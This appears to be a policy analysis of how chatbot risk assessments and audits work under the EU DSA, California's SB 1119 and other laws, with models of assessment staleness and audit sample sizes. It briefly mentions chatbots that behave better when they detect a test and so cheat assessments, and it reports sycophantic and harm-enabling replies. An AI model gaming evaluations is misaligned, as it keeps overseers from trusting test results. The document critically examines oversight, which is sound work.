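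Doctors may have seen some of the consequences. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of US patient records, found that after the release of GPT-4o, AI conversations had made psychosis worse in a high number of cases. The researchers caution that their design can't show that the model was the cause. More people were using chatbots by then, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about them.

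### Weaker safeguards in long conversations

A company can also test the right version and still miss a problem if its test conversations are too short. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to conversations, a chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. A teenager who sends 20 messages a night and gets 20 replies would reach that length in nine nights if she stayed in the same chat.

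One explanation is that a chatbot copies its own earlier mistakes, so a conversation that starts badly gets worse. Moore and colleagues adjusted for this and still found an effect of length. Each additional 100 messages raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the share that cultivated a relationship by about 6, and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about 4. The effect on sycophancy was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the difference could come from the users, because only those with very long conversations could supply 350 earlier messages, and their conversations may have been harder to handle from the start.

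The content of a user's earlier messages matters as well as the amount. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares how models respond when someone discloses self-harm plainly and when the same disclosure is part of a delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded about equally well in both cases. Llama 3.3 70B did worse when the user was delusional, and the safeguards in three smaller models largely failed. Anyone can download these weaker models, so a small companion app could run on one of them. Such an app would be far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, and a reassuring assessment of ChatGPT would not show how the app responds to delusional users.

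### Testing the product that people use

Researchers often test a chatbot through its developer interface, which lets software send messages directly to the model, because this is convenient when they have thousands of questions. But the public product may add hidden instructions, web search, memory and filters, so testing the model alone can lead to wrong conclusions about the product.

A dispute over election information shows the problem. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven AI products answered voters' questions about 63 close races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports 151,872 answers. NPR later reported, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), that 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong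 or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that its results on the web interface were comparable. If so, the objection doesn't invalidate Claude's score. But the nonprofit could give that answer only because it had tested both interfaces, and a regulator relying on a test of one could not have settled the dispute.

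The interface could matter even more for distressed users. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT can switch a conversation to a different model for safety reasons. OpenAI also applies extra safeguards to users it believes are under 18. A test through the developer interface would miss these protections, which could make ChatGPT look more dangerous than it is. It would also miss ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, which could make it look safer than it is. Testers can also add their own instructions. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which compares published tests on suicide and eating disorders with 20,000 real conversations, includes results for GPT-5 with a safety-focused prompt that an ordinary user wouldn't write.

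Moore and colleagues also used developer interfaces, so the good results for GPT-5.4 may not carry over exactly to ChatGPT. *DelusionEval* is the most careful independent study of the subject, but most ChatGPT users were not talking to the model it described. GPT-5.4 was never the default for free users. They had GPT-5.3 Instant when it came out, and OpenAI was moving them to GPT-5.6 Luna by August 2026, when the paper appeared.

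JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, describes a "pacing problem" in which companies release products faster than governments can regulate them or researchers can gather rigorous evidence.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

A simple model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that a company assesses the version of its chatbot that is live on 1 January. Updates that change its risks then arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. After a fraction *t* of the year, the chance that no such update has arrived is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this chance over the whole year gives the share of the year for which the assessed version can be expected to stay live:

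(1 − e^(−*r*)) / *r*

| Risk-changing updates a year (*r*) | Expected share of the year | In days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 231 |
| 2 | 43% | 158 |
| 6 | 17% | 61 |
| 11 | 9% | 33 |

The third row counts each of the six new default models as a change in risk, and the last row adds the five alterations. Both rows could overstate the problem. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant about as safe as the model it replaced, so an assessment of GPT-5.3 Instant may have remained roughly right after the switch. If only two updates a year matter, the assessed version lasts for 43% of the year. But the table leaves out memory, voice and other features, which can change the risk even when the model stays the same.

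The assumption that updates arrive at random also makes the yearly report look better. If a company released a new model exactly every two months and the assessment fell at a random point between two releases, the assessed version would stay current for only one more month on average, or 8% of the year. OpenAI's actual releases were somewhere between random and regular.

More frequent assessments would help, but they would take more work. With six risk-changing updates a year, an assessment every six months would describe the live version 32% of the time, a quarterly one 52% and a monthly one 79%. Nobody could write, audit and publish a full DSA assessment every month, so some lawmakers have tied new assessments to product changes.

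The public waits even longer to see the assessments. The first services the Commission designated under the DSA, in April 2023, completed their first assessments that year but didn't publish them until November 2024, 19 months after designation and roughly 15 months after the assessments were due. At six risk-changing updates a year, the chance that the assessed version is still in use after 15 months is about 1 in 1,800. Even at one update a year, the chance is 29%.

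Regulators receive the assessments much earlier, so the delay doesn't stop them from acting. It mainly affects parents, journalists and researchers. If OpenAI takes all the time the law allows, its assessment of ChatGPT will also be about 15 months old when the public first reads it. At the pace of the past year, OpenAI would have replaced the default model seven or eight times by then.

### The case for keeping a yearly date

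An assessment can examine how the company tests its releases, who can stop a launch and what happens when testers have doubts, as well as any particular version of the chatbot. These arrangements change more slowly than the models do, so a yearly review of them may stay accurate for most of the year.

A yearly report could not have caught the faulty GPT-4o update during the four days it was live, but it might have prevented it. If an assessor had asked OpenAI in late February 2025 to list the test a new model had to pass for each rule in its Model Spec, the list would have had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI would then have had about two months to add one before the April update.

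PwC approved Facebook's privacy procedures and missed the harm they allowed, which is a warning about this approach. At OpenAI, an assessor would have to ask whether the tests measure the right things. Tests also go out of date. OpenAI added its mental health and emotional reliance tests only after launching GPT-5, and by the time of GPT-5.5 Instant, some of its older tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. So the assessor would need to see the test results for every release since the last assessment, as well as the procedure for running the tests.

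A fixed date also leaves the company less room to avoid an assessment, because a regulator can see at once when a report is missing. If an assessment is required only after an important enough change, the company will usually be the first to decide whether a change qualifies. X apparently released Grok's image tools without a separate assessment, and the Commission was still investigating many months later.

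Yearly comparisons can also reveal a decline that happens in small steps. Suppose a chatbot's score for emotional reliance falls by one percentage point with each of six releases, and the company's test can't reliably detect a change of less than three points. Every release looks about as safe as the one before, so the company approves all six. An assessor who compares December's model with the previous January's would find a drop of six points. To make that comparison, the company has to keep the January model after removing it from the product, so that the same test can be run on both.

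## Laws that require a new assessment when the product changes

A law can keep assessments current by requiring a new one whenever the chatbot changes enough. California's SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law and signed on 10 September 2026, does this for companion chatbots. From 1 July 2027, anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in California must assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot that is new or "substantially modified".

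SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which can include ChatGPT and Gemini, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 1119 could therefore apply to ChatGPT in the same year as its first DSA assessment. It could also apply to small companion apps that the DSA's strictest tier will never cover.

### What an operator has to assess

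The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires a "comprehensive risk assessment" of the chatbot's design, configuration and operation with respect to users under 18. It must deal with four kinds of harm:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
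- unlawful discrimination

The operator must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm and describe the methods in general terms. It must cite the research and public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) it consulted, describe any tests of its own, and name or describe any child safety experts who helped develop new tests. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. This rule is useful because a company can train a model to do well on a test it has already seen. The operator must also take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it has identified.

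The law doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a score that the chatbot has to reach. It also excludes emotional harm that isn't severe, an exclusion that the advocacy group Children Now had objected to in the spring. If an operator acknowledged that lonely teenagers were coming to rely on its chatbot but concluded that the harm wasn't severe, this part of the law wouldn't require it to act.

Operators that keep children out don't have to do the assessment, and those that admit children don't have to assess the risks to adults. Until audits begin, no one outside the company is guaranteed to see the assessment, because the operator doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state. The operator must, however, publish a child safety policy that describes its protections in general terms.

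Parents can't sue over a missing assessment, though they can sue over violations of some of the law's other safeguards if their child suffers actual harm. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a missing assessment affected 100,000 children, the maximum penalty for negligence would be $500 million. But the law doesn't define an "affected" child, and a company would surely argue that no child is affected by a missing assessment.

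### How the yearly assessment disappeared

Earlier versions of SB 1119 required an annual assessment. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the drafts without dates, but their order matches the amendments that LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists for 25 June, 17 August and 28 August.

| | June draft | Mid-August draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the assessment is due | Every year, starting by 1 July 2027 | By 1 July 2027, then before each new or substantially modified chatbot | From 1 July 2027, before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
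| Must it use data from actual use? | Yes | No | No |
| General duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly public report by the Attorney General | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |

Business groups had opposed the yearly requirement from the start. In an April letter to state senators, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition called the assessments "overly prescriptive, product-specific, and recurring" and warned that companies would write less candidly if their assessments could become "fodder for litigation". American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that yearly assessments would be disproportionately expensive for small companies.

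The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy listed the yearly assessment among its reasons for supporting the bill. Some child advocates thought the bill was too weak. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an April analysis of a twin bill, AB 2023, records that the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted assessments to cover the risk of an AI "knowing it is being assessed and then cheating". The final text doesn't mention this risk, although a chatbot that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use would seem safer in an assessment than it is.

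The Attorney General's report would have summarised every audit and described common failings across the industry. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) predicted "major costs annually" for producing it, which may be why legislators dropped the report. As a result, California will have no regular public overview like the one the European Board for Digital Services writes about DSA assessments.

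The coalition was right that a company can't supply data from actual use for a chatbot that nobody has used yet. But most assessments under the final law will probably concern modified chatbots, whose operators have months of data on the previous version. Legislators could have kept the requirement for modifications and dropped it only for new products.

The two August amendments also changed which risks an operator must reduce. In April, Consumer Attorneys of California had asked for a general duty of care and for operators to mitigate every child safety risk, including those missing from their assessments. The mid-August draft included the duty of care, but it was removed eleven days later. The final text requires operators to mitigate only the risks identified in the assessment, so under this rule an operator doesn't have to reduce a risk it overlooks. The theory of self-assessment predicts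 that some companies will therefore search less thoroughly for risks.

Another late change removed the requirement for an initial assessment of existing products. Under the mid-August draft, operators would have had to assess every chatbot already on the market by 1 July 2027. Under the final text, an app that is available on that date and never changes substantially may never need one. Operators also have a reason to release their biggest updates in June 2027. A prosecutor could argue that an operator who modified a chatbot in June still "makes available" the modified version in July, but the more natural reading is that the duty applies only to releases after the law takes effect.

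The rewrite may have made the law easier to defend against the free-speech objection that led the Ninth Circuit to block the assessment duty in California's earlier children's design law. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analysed a version that would have required operators to assess the likelihood of harm, which is a matter of opinion. The final text mainly requires test results and methods, which are closer to facts. The committee notes that the Ninth Circuit has since rejected one broad free-speech challenge to the earlier law, though parts of that law remain blocked.

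### Four updates and one definition

SB 1119 defines a substantial modification as a "new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes its functionality or performance", but the bill doesn't define "materially". No court has interpreted the definition, so the following readings are only the most plausible ones.

A company that replaces its chatbot's model, as OpenAI did when it moved free users from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, would almost certainly need to do an assessment. On one reading, the condition about material change applies only to "other update", so every new version counts, however minor. But the word "other" suggests that versions and releases are also updates and that the condition applies to all three. A new default model would normally meet the condition anyway, because companies replace models to make the product perform better. OpenAI found these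 two models about equally safe, but that would not remove the requirement, because the definition concerns functionality and performance, not risk.

If every new default model counts as a change that requires an assessment, OpenAI would have needed six assessments for the changes it made between November 2025 and October 2026, compared with one under the draft that required yearly assessments, which industry opposed. The operator of a companion app that rarely changes would do fewer assessments than under that draft, and perhaps none. The law lets operators write one assessment for a "comparable set" of chatbots and reuse assessments written for other laws, which should reduce the work.

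Many companion apps run on a model that another company supplies. If the supplier replaces the model, the app's personality may change suddenly even though its own staff have written no new code. The definition covers an update "to a companion chatbot" no matter who makes the update, and the operator is responsible for the assessment. The supplier's schedule could therefore determine when a small company needs an assessment, unless the company can keep using the old model in the meantime.

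Adding memory to a chatbot that has never had it fairly clearly requires an assessment beforehand, because recalling last month's conversations is a new function. SB 1119 also regulates memory directly. Memory must be off by default for children under 16, and only a parent can turn it on. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the operator may provide it by default only with effective controls to stop it from weakening the chatbot's safeguards.

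A change to a default setting is harder to judge. Suppose an operator assesses a chatbot's memory feature in March, releases it switched off by default, and in September adds the necessary controls and switches it on for 16- and 17-year-olds. Many more teenagers would then use memory, so the chatbot has changed materially for them. The operator could argue that it had already assessed memory. That would be reasonable if the March assessment had tested long-term use by teenagers with memory on, but unconvincing if staff had assumed that few teenagers would use it. No new assessment is needed when a parent turns memory on for one child, because the operator has released nothing.

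An engineer could make a chatbot's tone warmer without adding a new function, by adding a sentence to its hidden instructions telling it to be more affectionate. This may not change the chatbot's "performance" if the word means only how well it completes tasks, but the change could be very important if the word includes how it behaves towards users. The second reading fits the law better, because SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from giving children "excessive praise or flattery" or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. It would be strange to regulate these behaviours but treat an update that increases them as immaterial.

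Even on that reading, the operator may not know in time that a change is material. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users didn't measure sycophancy, so its staff could honestly have thought the update made little difference to safety. A company that relies on its tests to decide whether an assessment is due will miss any change its tests don't measure.

The definition is weakest when small updates accumulate. Suppose an operator considers an update immaterial if it adds less than five minutes to the average teenager's daily time with the chatbot. It then releases ten updates that each add three minutes, for a total of half an hour. If the operator compares each version with the one before, it never does a new assessment. If it compares each version with the last one it assessed, the second update brings the total to six minutes and requires a new assessment.

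SB 1119 doesn't state which comparison to use. The phrase "materially changes its functionality" seems to refer to what a single update does, which favours the operator. A prosecutor could argue that ten planned steps amount to one modification, but would have to show that the steps belonged together. A rule that counted all changes since the last assessment would solve most of this problem.

### Triggers in the EU, the UK and China

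Other governments have tied new assessments to different events. The DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act are binding laws. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Chinese entry describes the draft measures on human-like AI services that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published in December 2025. A final version may differ.

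| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Deadline | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1119 | A new chatbot, or an update that materially changes functionality or performance | Before release | The operator, and later an auditor |
| EU Digital Services Act | A function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks | Before release, in addition to the yearly assessment | The Commission, the national regulator and an auditor; the public later |
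| UK Online Safety Act | A significant change to the service's design or operation | Before the change; Ofcom's guidance also expects a review at least once a year | Ofcom, if it asks; some large services must also publish summaries |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Good reason to think that the company's case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | Before release for a deliberate change, otherwise within a reasonable time; usually every six months for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office |
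| China's draft measures | A new human-like feature, a major change caused by new technology, 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, or signs of possible harm | When one of these occurs | The provincial internet regulator |

The DSA's trigger is narrower than California's and harder to apply. To decide whether a new voice is "likely to have a critical impact" on children's well-being, a company must first estimate its effect on them, which is what the assessment is supposed to find out. A company that doubts there is any danger can cite that doubt as a reason not to investigate. SB 1119 only requires the company to determine whether the product works differently, which its engineers can usually do before anyone has studied the risk.

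California's approach will also produce some assessments of little value. Making a chatbot much better at algebra materially changes its performance, but probably not its effect on lonely teenagers. If staff have to write a full assessment for every such improvement, they may start copying the previous one. The DSA avoids some of this waste, and its yearly assessment should eventually catch changes that the company wrongly judged harmless.

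The UK's duty falls between the DSA's and SB 1119's. A change to a service's design can be significant without adding a function, so the UK wording fits a change such as a warmer tone better than the DSA's does. But the new assessment has to cover only the effects of the proposed change, whereas SB 1119 requires a comprehensive assessment. A narrow assessment is quicker but more likely to miss how a new voice interacts with a memory feature the company added a year earlier.

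The EU's code of practice has the broadest trigger. Even if the model is unchanged, a company may have to update its report because people use the model differently, a serious incident has happened, or researchers have found better tests. This would suit companion chatbots well. But the code deals with the most advanced models, and the risks that every signatory must examine are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Emotional dependence isn't one of them, although manipulation could overlap with it.

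The thresholds in China's draft are simpler to check. If a companion app grew from 80,000 to 120,000 monthly users without changing its software, the draft would require the company to assess the app and send the report to the regulator. SB 1119 would not require a new assessment for that growth alone.

### When the company decides that nothing important has changed

Under SB 1119, an operator that decides an update is immaterial doesn't have to tell the state or write down its reasons. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a careful company that found no material change from one that never checked. New York City's law on hiring software had the same problem.

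A prosecutor who suspects that a company has skipped an assessment would have to learn about the update, obtain both versions and persuade a court that the difference was material. OpenAI's release notes would help a prosecutor learn about an update, but the developer of a small app may publish nothing more informative than "bug fixes and improvements". Skipping the assessment could also spare the company an audit as well as paperwork, because if an assessment finds an increased risk to children, the company must have the update audited before release.

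A fixed review date would close much of this gap. Once a year, the operator could list every update since its last assessment, explain in a sentence why each one did or didn't require a new assessment, and compare the current chatbot with the last version it assessed. The regulator could then test a few of the updates itself. The yearly comparison would also reveal small changes that add up, such as the half-hour increase that came three minutes at a time.

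This needn't mean a full assessment every year, which industry opposed. A company with 50 updates could probably prepare the list in a few days if it had kept proper records. SB 1119 does retain some fixed dates. Every two years, operators must have children and parents test whether they can find and use the safety features. Audits also follow a two-year cycle, but neither the tests nor the audits require a new assessment of the chatbot's risks.

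An early notice to the regulator, which Ofcom now expects from platforms, would work faster than a yearly list. But a company that wrongly considers an update insignificant will not send one, so notices help mainly with companies that already take the trigger seriously.

### Harm that grows without an update

A chatbot can become more dangerous while its software stays the same. Teenagers at one school might start using a homework assistant as a therapist, and the habit could spread through social media to thousands of others. The product would then have a use that its makers never assessed, even though they hadn't released an update.

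The risk to a single user can also grow, because safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations. Someone who continues the same chat every night may get less safe replies in November than in September, even if the model hasn't changed. A law that requires a new assessment only after an update would not require one in this case.

A yearly review would catch such changes if the company had to look at how people were using the chatbot, which is another reason to regret that the final version of SB 1119 dropped data from actual use. But a review on a fixed date can come long after a change. If a new habit is equally likely to appear at any time of the year, the next review will be six months away on average, and almost a year away if the habit appears just after the last one.

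Incident reports can arrive much sooner. SB 1119 requires operators to let outsiders report child safety incidents to them, and the Attorney General must set up a separate public complaints system by January 2028. But the law doesn't require a new assessment no matter how many reports come in, even if they all describe the same failure. The mid-August draft would have made operators report a child's death or serious self-harm to the Attorney General within 12 hours. Under the final text, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records, but it doesn't have to tell the state.

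Reports from a small app are also hard to interpret. Suppose that one child user in 10,000 has a serious incident each year. An app with 20,000 children would average two incidents a year, and by chance it would have four or more in about one year in seven. Its staff couldn't tell from four reports whether the chatbot had become more dangerous. An app with a million children would average 100, so a rise to 200 would be a clear warning. Regulators could see patterns across small apps if they pooled the reports, particularly where several apps use the same model.

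Dependence may produce few reports of any kind, so the operator would also need to monitor use over time, for example by counting how many under-18s reach their daily limit, talk late at night or return within minutes of ending a conversation. The law could require a new assessment when one of these figures rose by, say, a quarter in three months. This rule would apply even if the rise came from a warmer tone that the operator had considered immaterial.

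A rise in use would give the operator a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm, since students may have exams. Operators could collect most of these figures without anyone reading a conversation. But they would have to look at what children write to distinguish studying from loneliness, and that would reduce the privacy the law also aims to protect.

SB 1119 covers part of this gap with rules that apply whether or not anyone does an assessment. By default, an operator must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all its companion chatbots, and only a parent can change these limits. TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that such limits replace the operator's judgement about risk and suit a companion app better than an assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. This is a fair objection to applying the same limits to every product. But a time limit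 still works when a company misjudges an update or when children find a use for the chatbot that nobody expected.

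## What independent verification would have to include

Fixed rules such as SB 1119's time limits protect children only if operators follow them, so someone outside the company has to check. The law requires a "child safety audit" for this purpose. Chatbots already available need their first audit by 1 January 2029, and those launched later need one before launch. After that, operators must commission an audit every two years, and before releasing any substantial modification that they rate as more dangerous to children in their own risk assessment.

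In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the rule on modifications seems to apply only after the first audit. An operator could therefore release a riskier version in 2028 without an audit.

### Which companion apps escape the audit

Until 2032, an operator needs no audit if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was under $500 million. A companion app that charges $10 a month would need about 4.2 million subscribers paying for the whole year to reach that figure. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Snap are well above it, while dedicated companion apps such as Replika are almost certainly far below it.

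So the audits will mostly cover general assistants and chatbots inside social networks, where most teenagers talk to AI. JCOTS sees no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and other chatbots that people use for companionship, but that is no reason to leave out the small apps. They still have to assess their own risks, but nobody has to check those assessments until 2032, when a 13-year-old who starts using such an app in July 2027 will be 17 or 18.

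The exemption has a reason, which is that much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the size of the client. A $1 million audit takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but 20% at one with $5 million. A cheaper check for small apps, such as a standard set of test conversations run by the state, would have addressed this problem better than no check.

### What Illinois, Congress and the White House ask for

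In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that it applies to companies that train the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year together with their affiliates. (SB 1119's exemption mentions only the operator's own revenue, so a large company might argue that the small subsidiary running its companion app is exempt.)

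The Illinois audits cover catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that harmed thousands of teenagers in separate incidents would not meet that definition. MLex (2026) reports that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override new state duties of this kind, but the bill hasn't advanced. It would probably not affect SB 1119's audits, because they cover children's safety.

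A second federal proposal is much closer to SB 1119. The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a June 2026 Senate bill by Curtis and Schiff, proposes yearly audits of nearly all chatbots open to the public, with no exemption for small companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would set the standards and receive the reports.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed a voluntary White House agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

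In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep this promise by signing a contract on the last day. The accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems, so an auditor could meet all its requirements without considering emotional dependence.

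| | California's SB 1119 | Illinois's law | SAFE KIDS bill | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Harm to children | Catastrophes | Harm to children | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control over models |
| First audit | By January 2029 for existing chatbots | From January 2028 | Within a year or so, if it becomes law | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Frequency | Every two years, and before riskier modifications | Yearly | Yearly | No schedule |
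| Who gets the auditor's report | The operator; the Attorney General on request, with cause | The state and the public, with redactions | The FTC, in confidence | The board committee |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

SB 1119 lets operators choose and pay their own auditors. The same arrangement produced widespread false reports in Gujarat until researchers assigned auditors at random and rechecked their readings. The legislature recognized the conflict of interest and wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit section. Which version applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors. The governor signed AB 1405 in September 2026 and it should take effect in January 2027, so the shorter version should apply.

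The shorter version leaves out several safeguards in the longer one, which bars operators from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, requires auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest and methods, and makes the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury.

AB 1405 replaces part of this. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not:

- have a financial or other relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
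- audit a system that it helped to design or run
- assign someone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months

Auditors must also sign their reports, though not under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 doesn't mention fees that depend on the result, but such a fee would be hard to reconcile with the general rule on independence.

Nearly every chatbot now on the market could have its first SB 1119 audit done by a firm that AB 1405's rules don't cover. Those rules bind only registered auditors, and auditors don't have to register until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits. An operator that completes its audit in December 2028 could therefore use an unregistered firm. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but its shorter version doesn't define independence.

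Curtis and Schiff propose a much stricter rule. The auditor must not have received money from any chatbot provider in the past three years or during the audit, yet the provider must bear the cost of the audit. Read literally, the rule would make a firm that accepted a fee for one audit wait three years before doing another. It would also exclude most large accounting firms from the start, because they already work for Google, Meta or Microsoft. The bill would need a common fund, like the one in Gujarat, that collects fees from all providers and pays the auditors.

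The best argument against assigning auditors is that an assigned firm may lack the skills to audit a particular product. The state could deal with this by choosing from a list of qualified firms and keeping each one for two or three audits.

California will soon have something like that list. SB 813, another law from September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire one.

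### What the auditor may see

Under SB 1119, the auditor gets "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the job. The operator may require the auditor to read it on the premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The law gives the auditor no explicit right to question staff, test unreleased versions or examine conversations, each of which can reveal things the documentation doesn't.

| Access | What it can show | What it can miss |
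|---|---|---|
| Documents | Which risks staff identified, which tests they ran and who approved a release | Whether the chatbot behaves as the documents describe |
| The public product | The replies that users get, with the filters and hidden instructions in place | Rare failures, and the effect of months of personal history |
| Internal test versions | Problems in a new model before its release, and whether an older model was safer | How people will use the model |
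| Conversation logs | How often users are in distress, and how their use changes over months | Whether the chatbot caused the change |

Documents can show what a company failed to test. A list of OpenAI's release tests, for example, would have shown before the GPT-4o update that they didn't cover sycophancy. But the ICO's review of Snap's documents didn't establish whether My AI had harmed anyone.

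Testing the public product fills some of that gap and needs little help from the company. But it can't show whether a safe reply came from the model or from a filter on top of it, and filters can fail on unusual wording, other languages or very long chats. An auditor could test the two separately with an internal version that has the filters switched off. Auditors also need internal access to test a modification before its release, which is when SB 1119 requires the audit. With only documents, they would have to judge a new model by the company's own tests.

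Logs can expose problems that testers wouldn't think to look for. For example, Moore and colleagues found with *DelusionEval* that safeguards were weaker in long conversations, which a tester who starts a new chat for each question would miss.

But the most serious objection to deep access is that these records are some of the most private a company holds. Curtis and Schiff would have auditors use test accounts and "de-identified and aggregated evidence", without requiring access to any real child's messages. An auditor could still learn a good deal by running its own software inside the company's systems and taking out only totals, such as the share of under-18s who talk to the chatbot after midnight. The auditor would have to leave small groups out of the results, since a total for "14-year-olds in one village" might describe one child. Adults could also volunteer their transcripts, as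 the people in *DelusionEval* did. These methods would not show exactly what lonely 14-year-olds hear from a chatbot after six months, but society may reasonably decide that protecting their privacy is more important than finding out.

Companies also object that auditors could leak trade secrets. This is a good reason to protect a model's internal parameters, which a rival could copy, but a much weaker reason to withhold safety test results.

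### How many conversations an auditor has to test

Suppose a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, for example by helping a suicidal user write a goodbye note. The chance that an auditor sees no failures in *n* independent test conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This is 5% when *np* is about 3. So an auditor who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

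| Tests without a failure | Failure rate the tests can rule out | Failures a day at that rate, in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

A chatbot that fails in 1 of 50,000 conversations would, more often than not, get through 30,000 test conversations without a failure. That result would look impressive in a public summary, but the chatbot would still fail 20 times a day if it had a million conversations a day. If the auditor saw one failure, they would need about 47,000 tests, rather than 30,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

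Small tests are therefore much better at showing that a chatbot is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. The Center for Countering Digital Hate needed only 120 prompts to establish a problem with GPT-5's answers. If it had found no harmful answers, it could have ruled out only failure rates above 1 in 40.

An auditor can run far fewer tests by focusing on the conversations most likely to go wrong. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in crisis, and the chatbot fails only in those. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then mean it fails one crisis user in ten, which 30 crisis conversations would probably reveal. To keep failures to one a day, the chatbot could fail no more than one crisis user in 1,000, and an auditor could check that with about 3,000 crisis conversations instead of 3 million ordinary ones. To design that test, the auditor has to know how common crisis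 conversations are and how people in crisis write, and the company's logs are the best source for both.

The formula also assumes that each test is a new situation. An auditor who sends 300 prompts 100 times each has 30,000 conversations, but if some prompts always cause a failure and others never do, the repeats add nothing. The auditor has then tested 300 situations and can rule out only failure rates of 1 in 100 or higher.

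Auditors also have to assess the replies. Reading 30,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, so they will use another AI model to judge them. If that model misses a fifth of the failures, auditors need 37,500 conversations to reach the same conclusion. A chatbot may also behave better than usual when it detects a test, and running more tests will not correct for that.

Emotional dependence doesn't fit this calculation, because no single reply counts as the failure. An auditor would need to compare similar people over weeks, some with a feature such as memory and some without it. The auditor would probably learn more about dependence from the company's own feature trials than from another 30,000 test chats.

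SB 1119 does not specify how many tests to run. The auditor must document the testing behind each safeguard, but the operator may have done all of that testing. Curtis and Schiff would have the auditor test the chatbot's actual replies, under standards that the FTC would write.

### What counts as a pass

Auditors in Illinois check whether companies comply with their own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). As with the DSA audits, a company can meet all its targets by setting easy ones, but the Illinois law does at least specify which subjects the standards must address.

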